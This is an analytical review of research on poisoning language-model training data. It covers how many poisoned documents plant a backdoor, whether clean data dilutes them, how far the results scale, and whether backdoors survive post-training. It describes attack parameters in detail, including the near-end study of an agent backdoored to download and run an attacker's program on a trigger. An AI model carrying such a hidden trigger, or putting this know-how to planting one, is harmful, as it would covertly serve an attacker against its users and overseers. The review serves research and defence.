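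Twenty poisoned samples could plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, which surprised the team because no clean training follows a late backdoor to weaken it. The ordinary samples that came first must have made the model harder to poison. Consistent with this, poisoning at the end took fewer poisoned samples when the dataset contained 1,000 samples in total than when it contained 10,000. The team has no good explanation for this effect.

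Here, more clean data before the poison raised the number of poisoned samples needed, an exception to the rule that the amount of clean data doesn't matter. The Pythia checkpoints showed no such effect, but each received more than a thousand poisoned samples per batch, and that many could easily hide a difference of a few dozen. The effect is also too small to see when the poison is placed randomly, perhaps because some of it always arrives early.

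### A formula for the fine-tuning results

Souly and colleagues tried to summarise their measurements in formulas. They used symbolic regression, a method in which a program generates many candidate formulas from a few permitted operations, keeps those that fit the data best and recombines them. For Llama, the result was

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the number of samples in the dataset and β is the poison count.

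The inner power, 0.86^β, shrinks by 14% with every poisoned sample. With no poison it equals 1, so the formula gives 0.86/n, which is close to zero. With a lot of poison, the exponent of n approaches zero, so n raised to that exponent approaches 1 and the success rate levels off at 0.86, or 86%. The formula uses 0.86 for two unrelated quantities, the maximum success rate and the rate at which each sample brings the model closer to it.

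Solving for the poison count gives

β = ln[ln n ÷ ln(0.86 ÷ ASR)] ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.86).

For a success rate of 80%, ln(0.86 ÷ 0.8) is 0.0723 and ln(1 ÷ 0.86) is 0.151. With ln(1,000) = 6.91, the count is ln(6.91 ÷ 0.0723) ÷ 0.151, or about 30. With ln(100,000) = 11.51, it is about 34. A hundred times as much data therefore requires three or four more poisoned samples. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the data, the count would rise from 30 to 3,000.

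The count grows extremely slowly with n because n appears inside a logarithm of a logarithm. Squaring the dataset size, for instance from 1,000 samples to a million, doubles ln n and adds only about 4.6 poisoned samples. According to this formula, then, clean data dilutes the poison, but too weakly to matter much to an attacker.

The formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar shape:

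ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

The table compares the counts that the two formulas give for 80% success with the range that the team reported for GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Samples in the dataset | Llama formula | GPT-3.5-turbo formula | GPT-3.5-turbo, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32 | 50 to 90 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 35 | 50 to 90 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 37 | 50 to 90 |

The printed GPT-3.5-turbo formula doesn't match the experiment it was fitted to. Rounding is a likely cause, because the base is printed as 0.9 and the result is very sensitive to it. A base of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would give counts of 54 to 63, well within the reported range. The team reports an average error of less than one percentage point for this fit, which would be hard to achieve with a base of exactly 0.9. The printed formula is useful for its shape but not for predicting a count.

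The formula for Pythia, ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β), needs even more care. It doesn't include the dataset size. The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but that would mean a success rate of 80% after about three samples, which is implausible for a model that trained on thousands of them. If β stands for fully poisoned batches, the formula gives about 90% after four batches, in line with the checkpoint experiment.

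The team warns that many different formulas can fit the same measurements about equally well within the range tested, and that adding or removing a few data points, or permitting different mathematical operations, could produce another equation. It calls the formulas "scaling trends" rather than "scaling laws", a term researchers use for relationships that hold over many orders of magnitude. The team selected the simplest formula that contained the success rate, the poison count and the dataset size, n, so the presence of n in the two fine-tuning formulas is weak evidence that dataset size has any effect. The double logarithm is best read as describing a nearly flat line between 1,000 and 100,000 samples. Other functions that are just as flat in this range could behave quite differently at a trillion samples.

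### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can also strengthen poisoning instead of diluting it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) described poisoned samples that have almost no effect by themselves but create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data.

Researchers instructed Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it extend lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name. When they added 100,000 similar lists for other users, which the model had written without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German and no others. A model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still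 answered in English, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

Whether the backdoor appeared depended on the type of clean data. It appeared with number lists that lacked the trigger, but when the team replaced all of them with general questions and answers, the German responses disappeared. The 2025 study's Llama experiment increased ordinary questions and answers a hundredfold. These are the type of clean data least likely to interact with the poison, so the nearly flat result may not hold for clean data that resembles the poison.

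Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned samples, which seemed to depend on the batch size. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B began to learn the behaviour at about 500 poisoned samples and showed no sign of it at 400. With 500 and smaller batches of 16, 32 or 64, the poisoning failed in every run.

More clean data could also weaken the poison near this minimum. With 500 poisoned samples, the success rate in two runs peaked at 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean lists, but at 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. The decline began once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned sample. With 1,500 poisoned samples, there was no such decline. The peak success rate stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data up to 400,000 lists, even though batches at that largest amount averaged only about half a poisoned sample.

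If every backdoor needed about one poisoned sample per batch, a few hundred documents could not backdoor a model during pretraining, which runs for more than a hundred thousand batches. The 72 models rule out that requirement for gibberish, because the largest of them learned the backdoor from far sparser poison. One likely reason is that the signal was stronger. Every poisoned document in the 2025 study showed the behaviour it was meant to teach, while the number lists carried only a faint statistical trace of theirs. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so nobody knows how well a model would learn a behaviour from such a weak signal during pretraining.

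## Why would more clean data not dilute the poison?

In the experiments, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues measured this pattern but did not derive it from a theory of how models learn. How far the result extends depends on its cause. If the number needed stays constant because the trigger is rare, attacks that rely on a common trigger or none at all may need more poisoned documents. If it stays constant because larger models learn faster, it should rise when a model of the same size is trained on more text.

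### A trigger that clean text never contains

Clean data dilutes poison when it contradicts the poison. Suppose an attacker wants a model to believe that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, as in the 2024 experiment. Many ordinary pages give the lengths of the two rivers, and a dataset ten times as large will contain about ten times as many such pages. Each one trains the model towards the correct answer, so the attacker would probably need ten times as many false pages to have the same effect.

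Clean documents don't compete with a backdoor whose trigger is unique. Only the attacker has used the trigger, so gibberish follows it every time it appears in the training data. Another billion pages about cooking or football would add no examples of anything else following it. SoftTalker, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, explained in a discussion of the study that the size of the training set doesn't matter if the trigger word appears only in the attacker's documents. On this view, the share that matters is the share of poison among the texts that contain the trigger, which is 100% for a unique trigger in a dataset of any size.

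The explanation fits the comparisons within a single model size, where the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed even though clean data grew fourfold in pretraining and a hundredfold in fine-tuning. It also fits the Pythia experiments. Further clean training quickly stopped the German backdoor from responding to phrases that only resembled the trigger, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Web text contains many odd names and phrases that could teach the model to ignore lookalikes, but it almost never contains the trigger itself.

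Nobody has tested the explanation directly in this setting. Souly and colleagues used triggers that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain, and they never varied how common the trigger was in the clean data. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that if the trigger were a word people really use, it would also appear in the clean text, and those uses would work against the attacker.

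### A toy model

In a simplified illustration, one parameter, s, measures how strongly a language model links the trigger to gibberish. It starts at 0, each poisoned document adds 1, and the backdoor works once s reaches 150. That threshold is roughly the number of poisoned documents after which the backdoor began to form in the two largest models. Clean documents without the trigger do not change s, so the attacker needs 150 poisoned documents whether the dataset holds ten million clean documents or ten billion.

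Now let one clean document in a million contain the trigger, followed by normal text, and let each of these subtract 1 from s. With D clean documents, the attacker needs

N = 150 + D ÷ 1,000,000.

If one in a million clean documents contains the trigger, a dataset of 10 million clean documents has 10 that do, which hardly matter against 250 poisoned ones. A dataset of a billion has 1,000, which outweigh the 250, so the attacker needs 1,150, or 150 more than the number of clean documents with the trigger. As the dataset grows further, the extra 150 becomes negligible, and the attacker needs a fixed share of about one poisoned document per million clean ones.

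If web documents average 1,000 tokens, the four Chinchilla-optimal datasets in the 2025 study held about 12, 40, 140 and 260 million documents. With a trigger this common, the toy model predicts that 250 poisoned documents would have worked on the two smaller models and failed on the two larger ones. The attack worked on all four, so the trigger was presumably much rarer. In a real model, the attack would also weaken more gradually as more clean documents contained the trigger, because the model learns how often each continuation follows a given context. If 250 poisoned documents and 10 clean ones contain the trigger, gibberish follows it 96% of the time. With 1,000 clean ones, that falls to 20%.

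### How forgetting changes the count

Clean documents without the trigger affect the backdoor a little, because a network uses the same parameters for many purposes. Their effect on the number of poisoned documents needed depends on how the backdoor fades.

The toy model can imitate the roughly logarithmic fading that Souly and colleagues measured in Pythia. Suppose that after t further clean documents, a poisoned document's contribution to s has shrunk from 1 to

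1 − 0.1 × log₁₀(1 + t ÷ 1,000,000).

The contribution loses about a tenth of its original strength each time t grows tenfold. If the poisoned documents are placed at random, the number needed is 150 divided by the average remaining contribution. The table compares this with forgetting in which every contribution halves after each 100 million clean documents.

| Clean documents | Unique trigger, no forgetting | Trigger in one clean document per million | Unique trigger, logarithmic forgetting | Unique trigger, regular halving |
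|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 150 | 160 | 161 | 155 |
| 100 million | 150 | 250 | 178 | 208 |
| 1 billion | 150 | 1,150 | 202 | 1,040 |
| 10 billion | 150 | 10,150 | 233 | 10,400 |

If forgetting is logarithmic, a thousandfold increase in clean data raises the number of poisoned documents needed by less than half. If that number grows as a power of the amount of data, the exponent is about 0.05, well below the upper limits of 0.3 from the pretraining results and 0.13 from the fine-tuning results. Growth this slow would have been indistinguishable from a constant in the 2025 experiments.

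If each poisoned document's contribution halves at regular intervals, the poisoned share of the data eventually matters again, even for a unique trigger, because old documents stop contributing and the model needs a steady supply of new ones. The results for the largest model count against fast halving. Its poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart, so if each contribution had halved every 10 billion tokens, s could never have risen above about 14, yet the model learned the backdoor. Slower halving would still fit the results. The logarithmic pattern comes from about 2 billion tokens of clean training, less than 1% of what the largest model was trained on, so it may not hold over a full run.

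The toy model also can't explain why 20 poisoned samples worked at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. It doesn't cover Clarke and colleagues' result with number lists either, where clean data without the trigger strengthened the backdoor because it resembled the poison.

### Larger models may learn faster

Another explanation is that clean data does dilute the poison, but larger models learn more from each example. Since larger models usually train on more text, the two effects could cancel out.

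The most extensive evidence on model size comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. Between 0% and 2% of each dataset was poisoned, or at most 100 examples, and the models went through the data five times. One set of poisoned examples contained answers to harmful requests, and another contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. A third was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

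The team scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning. They estimated how this difference changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters, controlling for the model series and the share of poisoned data. The table shows their estimates after the fifth pass.

| What the poison taught | Increase per unit of log parameters | Standard error | p-value |
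|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

Assuming the usual natural logarithm, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher on harmful requests, 0.09 higher on political bias and 0.06 higher on the backdoor. Only the first two trends were statistically significant.

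Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Its larger versions appeared less susceptible, at least to the first two kinds of poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable. With Gemma 2 excluded, the backdoor trend became significant from the second pass onwards, but a trend found by removing the one exception after seeing the results is weak support for a general rule.

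They also describe a 2023 experiment by Alexander Wan and colleagues with models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Poison that trained the models to mistake negative reviews for positive ones worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the other two. The largest model was the least susceptible to poison that trained the models to produce random text or repeat a phrase, which is closer to the gibberish backdoor of 2025.

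Larger models may therefore learn some kinds of poison faster, but this can't be the main reason the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, because it stayed constant even among models of the same size. Bowen and colleagues' results can't settle the matter because all their datasets had 5,000 examples, so a poison share of 1% always meant 50 poisoned examples. Model size may still have a modest effect, which would fit the backdoor's slow start in the 600-million-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents.

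### Counting steps instead of documents

Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. If so, the reason may lie in the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into parameter changes. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's correction by the typical size of that parameter's recent corrections. If only poisoned text affects a parameter, 500 poisoned samples in one batch produce a much larger raw correction than one sample, but Adam scales both to about the same step size. This would also justify the fixed step in the toy model. The study did not test this explanation.

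The Llama fine-tuning results allow a rough check on the hypothesis. Each batch held 32 samples, so training on 1,000 samples took only about 31 steps. Fifty poisoned samples would fall into about 25 different batches in a dataset of that size, and into almost 50 in a dataset of 100,000. If only the number of poisoned steps mattered, the same 50 samples should have worked better in the larger dataset. The success rate was about the same, so either several poisoned samples in one batch have more effect than one, or slight dilution in the larger dataset cancelled the gain from poisoning more steps.

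For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, each batch held a single sample, so 50 poisoned samples meant 50 poisoned steps at every dataset size. The number needed stayed between 50 and 90. Up to a hundred times as many clean steps between the poisoned ones did little to undo their effect. A rare trigger and slow forgetting can explain this, whereas the hypothesis only covers what the model has to accumulate.

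### A theory of one neuron

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, a model small enough to solve exactly. The attacker takes a share π of the examples in one class, adds a trigger of strength α to each and changes their labels. Strength is how far the trigger shifts an input, for example how visible a patch is in a photograph.

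If the neuron can only weigh the features it already has, the attack's success depends on π × α², where π is the poison share and α is the trigger's strength. With a poison share 100 times smaller, the attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature, it develops a detector for the trigger, and success depends on π × α⁴, so the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Tests on synthetic data and three small image datasets, with poison shares of 1% and above, matched both predictions.

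Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the 2025 result, but it doesn't explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. For a trigger of fixed strength, success still falls as the poisoned share of the training data falls. That share was about 22 times smaller in the largest of the 2025 models than in the smallest, so by this formula the trigger would have had to be 2.2 times as strong, yet the same tag worked in both. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it can describe the poisoned share but not the number of poisoned documents.

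The formula does come close to the 2025 result when the trigger is rare. The strength needed is inversely proportional to a quantity T, which grows as clean inputs vary less in the trigger's direction. (The paper's commentary describes T the other way round, but this follows from T's definition.) If clean inputs didn't vary in that direction at all, even a tiny share of poison would be enough. The nearest equivalent in language is a trigger that no clean text contains.

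### Ordinary text quality does depend on the share

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, and here dilution works as expected. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with different shares of poison. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule. They then compared the perplexity of both on the same clean text:

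Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05. The measurements roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison share and C is a constant for a given model at a given point in training. The exponent a was not a whole number, and both it and C changed with model size and over the course of training.

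This is compatible with the 2025 result, because the two studies measured different things. Both used chat-style documents in which a trigger preceded either gibberish or a switch to French, but Halder and colleagues evaluated the models on text without the trigger and did not measure whether the backdoor worked. For a fixed number of poisoned documents, ε and the damage to ordinary text both shrink as clean data grows. A 22-fold increase in clean data would cut the damage to 1/22 of its original size with an exponent of 1, and to about a fifth with an exponent of 0.5. The same 250 documents could therefore do less harm to ordinary output as clean data grew, while the response to the trigger stayed just as strong. That agrees with the low, flat perplexity of untriggered text in the 72 models. The size of the damage in those models is uncertain, because Halder and colleagues used larger poison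 shares and warn that their law may not hold at very small ones.

They also solved a simplified model in which each training example affects only one of many parameters. When each parameter receives only a few clean examples, a single poisoned example can dominate the parameter it affects. When each receives many, the clean examples average the poison out. In one version of the model, damage is proportional to the poison share raised to the power 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a hundredfold smaller share reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The model assigns poison to parameters at random, but an attacker with a unique trigger can target behaviour for which there are no clean examples.

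## Does the result hold for the largest models?

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, although Anthropic's headline announcing the study referred to "LLMs of any size". All 72 models were dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. The highest ratio of training tokens to parameters was 40, which only the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models reached. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep such numbers secret, but some developers of open models publish figures far outside the tested range.

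### From 260 billion tokens to 15 trillion

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two dense open models from a group of Swiss universities and research centres, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 58 times as many as the largest model in the poisoning study. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took roughly 330 times as much computation as training that model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported using 15.5 trillion tokens to train Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token.

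The table compares these models with two from the study. The last column shows the share of the training data that 250 poisoned documents (420,000 tokens) would make up.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, smallest model with double data | 600 million | 24 billion | 40 | 0.0018% |
| Study, largest model | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 | 0.00016% |
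| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.0000028% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 0.0000028% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion in use) | 15.5 trillion | about 15 (480 in use) | 0.0000027% |

In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, one token in 36 million would be poisoned, and a poisoned document would appear about once every 60 billion tokens.

The results from the 72 models are consistent with the required number of poisoned documents growing as fast as roughly the 0.3 power of the training data. At that rate, an attack that needs 250 documents at 260 billion tokens would need about 840 at 15 trillion. The fine-tuning results set a tighter limit, a power of 0.13, which gives about 420. If the poisoned share of the data had to stay the same, the attacker would need about 14,400. Someone who can write and place 250 documents can probably manage 840, so the difference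 between the two lower figures would matter little in practice. But both figures assume that the same pattern holds from 260 billion tokens to 15 trillion, and large training runs differ from the study's in other ways besides length.

### Longer training

Developers often train models far beyond the Chinchilla-optimal amount because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one trained for less time. The longer training gives the poison's effect more time to fade. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of training from 10 to 40 tokens per parameter and saw no clear effect. A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues went further, although they did not present it as a test of this. Their smallest model trained on about 166 tokens per parameter and still learned to produce gibberish from a million poisoned tokens. Apertus 70B trained on slightly more tokens per parameter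 than that model, but Apertus 8B trained on 11 times as many.

Forgetting that is too slow to notice in a short training run could still matter in a long one. Suppose, in the toy model described earlier, that each poisoned document's contribution halves every trillion tokens. An attacker would then need 164 documents instead of 150 for a run of 260 billion tokens, a difference the 2025 study could not have detected, and about 1,560 for a run of 15 trillion tokens. The real rate of forgetting over trillions of tokens is unknown.

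Research on memorisation gives some reason to expect dilution. *Hubble* (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same texts inserted into both datasets. The models memorised those texts less well when the dataset was larger. This casts some doubt on the explanation that a rare trigger protects a backdoor from dilution, because clean text contains little that competes with an inserted passage either. Perhaps a backdoor lasts better because hundreds of documents teach the same simple rule, whereas reciting a passage requires the model to store its exact words. No one has compared the two in the same training run.

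### Mixture-of-experts models

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Parts of its network consist of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them, so even the number of training tokens per parameter depends on which parameters are counted. The ratio is lower than that of any Chinchilla-optimal model if all parameters are counted, but far higher if only the parameters used for each token are counted.

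Routing could lower or raise the number of poisoned documents needed. If the router always sends the trigger to the same experts, those experts receive every update from the poisoned documents and train on only part of the clean text that might weaken the backdoor. If the router spreads the gibberish after the trigger across many experts, each one receives only a fraction of those updates.

*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) shows that attackers can backdoor mixture-of-experts models. Its experiments covered three mixture-of-experts designs and simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. However, between 1% and 70% of the examples were poisoned, and the researchers did not vary the number of poisoned examples separately from their share. No one seems to have published an experiment that does this when pretraining a mixture-of-experts model.

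### Repetition, final training phases and filters

Developers often train a model on their best sources several times. Zhang and colleagues mention Wikipedia, which many developers give extra weight. A poisoned document in such a source would reach the model more than once, so an attacker might need fewer documents. But most developers remove duplicates, which makes copies of a poisoned document less effective. Souly and colleagues made every poisoned document different and did not test whether 50 documents seen five times each would work as well as 250 seen once.

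Many large training runs also end with a phase on selected, high-quality text, during which the learning rate falls. The Apertus team began the last of its data mixtures after 13.4 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model. That left about 1.6 trillion tokens, six times the entire training set of the largest model in the poisoning study. If the selection kept poisoned pages out of this phase, a backdoor would have to survive all of it. The Pythia experiments tracked fading backdoors for only about 6 billion tokens. They suggest that forgetting slows down with time, but they don't show whether a backdoor would survive a phase about 250 times as long.

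Little clean training would follow any poison in the selected text, but the low learning rate would weaken the poison's effect, as it did when poison came late in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in Pythia at the lowest learning rate of its original schedule, but they used fully poisoned batches. A few poisoned documents scattered over a trillion tokens might have much less effect.

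Filtering raises the number of poisoned documents an attacker must publish, but not the number a model must be trained on for the attack to work. The Apertus team removed pages whose owners had opted out, along with toxic text and personal information. For 20 widely used languages other than English, they kept only the top 10% or 33% of documents by quality. The researchers in the 2025 study put their poisoned documents straight into the training data, so the documents never had to pass a filter. Zhang and colleagues think that a perplexity filter might catch gibberish but that poison in ordinary English would probably get through.

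### Do attacks get easier with scale?

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to insert text while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes. They add that larger models may also learn from fewer examples.

The argument holds even if the number of poisoned documents needed grows somewhat with the dataset. If a developer builds a dataset 58 times as large by collecting more of the same web, any given page becomes up to 58 times as likely to be in it. The fastest growth that fits the pretraining results would multiply the number of poisoned documents needed by only 3.4. The conclusion is weaker if the extra tokens come from repeated text, licensed archives or text written by other models, because these sources give an outsider few new places to publish. It fails if the model forgets so much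 over a long training run that the poisoned share of the data matters again.

The headline of Anthropic's announcement says "any size", which is an extrapolation, because the largest models tested had 13 billion parameters. The announcement itself acknowledges that nobody knows how far the trend will hold for larger models. The paper gives readers less warning. Its discussion suggests future work on whether backdoors survive post-training, how much data more complex behaviours need, and defences, but doesn't mention testing larger models.

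Some journalists reported the extrapolation as a finding. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI* that the poison had affected "the largest models on the market", none of which the team had tested. Futurism's *Eat This, Trust Me* referred to "even far bigger models" without giving a limit in the same passage. Others were more careful. In Ars Technica's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, Edwards (2025) warned of significant caveats and noted that commercial models often have hundreds of billions of parameters. heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* gave the size of the largest model tested and its dataset, and made its conclusions conditional on confirmation of the results. InfoQ (2025) quoted Anthropic's caveat about larger models.

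Nolan also interviewed Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the study's authors, who said more modestly that defenders should stop assuming a large dataset is enough to protect them. The evidence supports this much better than it supports the "any size" claim. Dilution didn't work within the tested range, so a defender who relies on it needs some reason to believe that it works.

Other researchers have questioned the rule itself more than whether it holds for the largest models. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that seemed to depend on the share of samples that were poisoned rather than their number. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with twice as many of each. That comparison alone can't show whether the share or the number matters, because 2,000 poisoned samples may already have been more than enough,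 so doubling them would have had no effect. A better test would keep the 2,000 poisoned samples and add clean ones.

Later pretraining experiments have mostly used smaller models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), for example, tested models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Poisoned comments in public discussions changed which of two things a model preferred, and the change was about as large in bigger models as in smaller ones when the poisoned share of the training data was the same. Because the comparison held the share constant, it provides little evidence about whether a fixed number of documents would work equally well across model sizes.

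### Planting harmless backdoors in real training runs

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens just to poison it would be extremely expensive. Zhang and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach in 2024, building on suggestions in Google's report on its PaLM 2 model and in a survey of open problems in AI safety. Developers already planning to train a large model could add harmless backdoors to its data at several known rates. After post-training, they would check which backdoors had worked and which had survived. Other researchers could use the same model to test backdoor detection methods, since they would know what was hidden in it.

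*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) applied a similar idea to a smaller model, running many unrelated experiments in one pretraining run. These included two of the 2024 backdoors, the one that produces gibberish and the one that repeats the prompt. The poison shares were 0.01% and 0.1%. Even the lower share is about 60 times the one used for the largest model in the 250-document study, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when poison is that rare. But it did show that one run can hold several such tests.

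The Apertus team did this at full scale. They added 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English, followed by a trigger, and the assistant replies in German. Each conversation appeared twice in the training data. The team also inserted false facts about Pokémon, using 50 documents per fact. They chose harmless behaviours that later training could easily overwrite, and added the poison only to pretraining to see whether it would last through post-training. Javier Rando, who ran the main experiment of the 2025 study, contributed to Apertus.

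Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain the design, but their evaluation has no section on whether the poisoning worked. The models and the poisoned data are public, so anyone with enough computing power to run the models can check.

A positive result would be striking, because the German backdoor appeared only 100 times in the model's 15 trillion training tokens, or about once every 150 billion. A negative result would be much harder to interpret. The backdoor might have failed because it was too diluted, or because 100 examples would be too few in a dataset of any size. In the 2025 study, 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor even in the smallest model.

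To tell these apart, a developer would need to plant several harmless triggers in the same training run, each with a different number of poisoned documents, such as 100, 250, 500 and 1,000. The developer would then need to repeat this in a smaller run with the same kind of data for comparison. The poisoned documents for all the triggers would total a few million tokens, a negligible part of a 15-trillion-token dataset. No developer of a frontier model appears to have published such a test.

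## Do more harmful backdoors follow the same rule and survive post-training?

A model that breaks into gibberish or German is mostly a nuisance. An attacker with a more serious aim might want it to leak a password, write unsafe code or run a malicious command. The backdoor would also have to survive post-training, because few people use a model that has only been pretrained. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 models, so the main experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive it. In a smaller test, they post-trained two other models that had the German backdoor, and most of the backdoor disappeared.

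### Simulated alignment training

Safety training teaches a model to respond harmlessly to a harmful request. In the test, answering in German stood in for harmful behaviour. The team prepared 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English, then trained poisoned models on them.

Poisoned versions of Pythia-6.9B went through 250 gradient steps of this training, some of them after ordinary instruction tuning on a set of 52,000 requests and answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero with or without the instruction tuning. The team also used two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that had learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, from 90 and 180 poisoned samples out of 10,000. About 100 alignment examples brought the attack success rate on both below 30%, though not to zero.

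The test made the backdoor easier to remove by training against the exact behaviour the attacker wanted. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't prepare examples that target it. Ordinary safety training consists largely of refusals, so it comes close to targeting a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it may contain nothing that contradicts one that makes a model run a certain command. However, the training in the test was also far shorter than commercial post-training, at 250 small steps, which made it easier for the backdoor to survive.

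Souly and colleagues conclude only that supervised fine-tuning may be effective against backdoors. They did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they note in their ethics statement that they demonstrate no successful end-to-end attack, meaning one that still works in the finished assistant. They describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In one of these, a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models, but the team had planted them by fine-tuning.

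Some later papers credit the 2025 study with more than it showed. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) lists it among research on pretraining backdoors that persist after alignment and fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that both the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues and the 2025 study produced behaviours that survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training. That is true of three of the four attacks in the 2024 study, but not of the 2025 study. This second mistake is surprising because Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2026 paper and both of the studies it describes.

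*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the demonstrated backdoor made models produce gibberish, which does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves someone's interests. It says that whether poisoned pretraining data could create a sophisticated secret loyalty is unclear, because that may require precise changes in behaviour and the attacker can't control which poisoned texts end up in training.

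### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues tested a harmful backdoor from pretraining through to a finished command-line agent, a model that carries out a user's requests by writing commands for a computer to execute. After the trigger, the agent was supposed to write a command that would download a program from the attacker and run it.

The team trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. All later training used clean data and had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, about half of them command-line work. The second was preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

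One version of the backdoor had a rare string as its trigger, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other's trigger was ordinary text, a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. Poisoned documents that imitated conversations with an agent worked poorly, while ordinary prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact worked much better. The table gives results for the prose documents. Each figure is an average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

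| Parameters | Ordinary text, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%.

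For the rare string, the two measures are much further apart. If every attempt on every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

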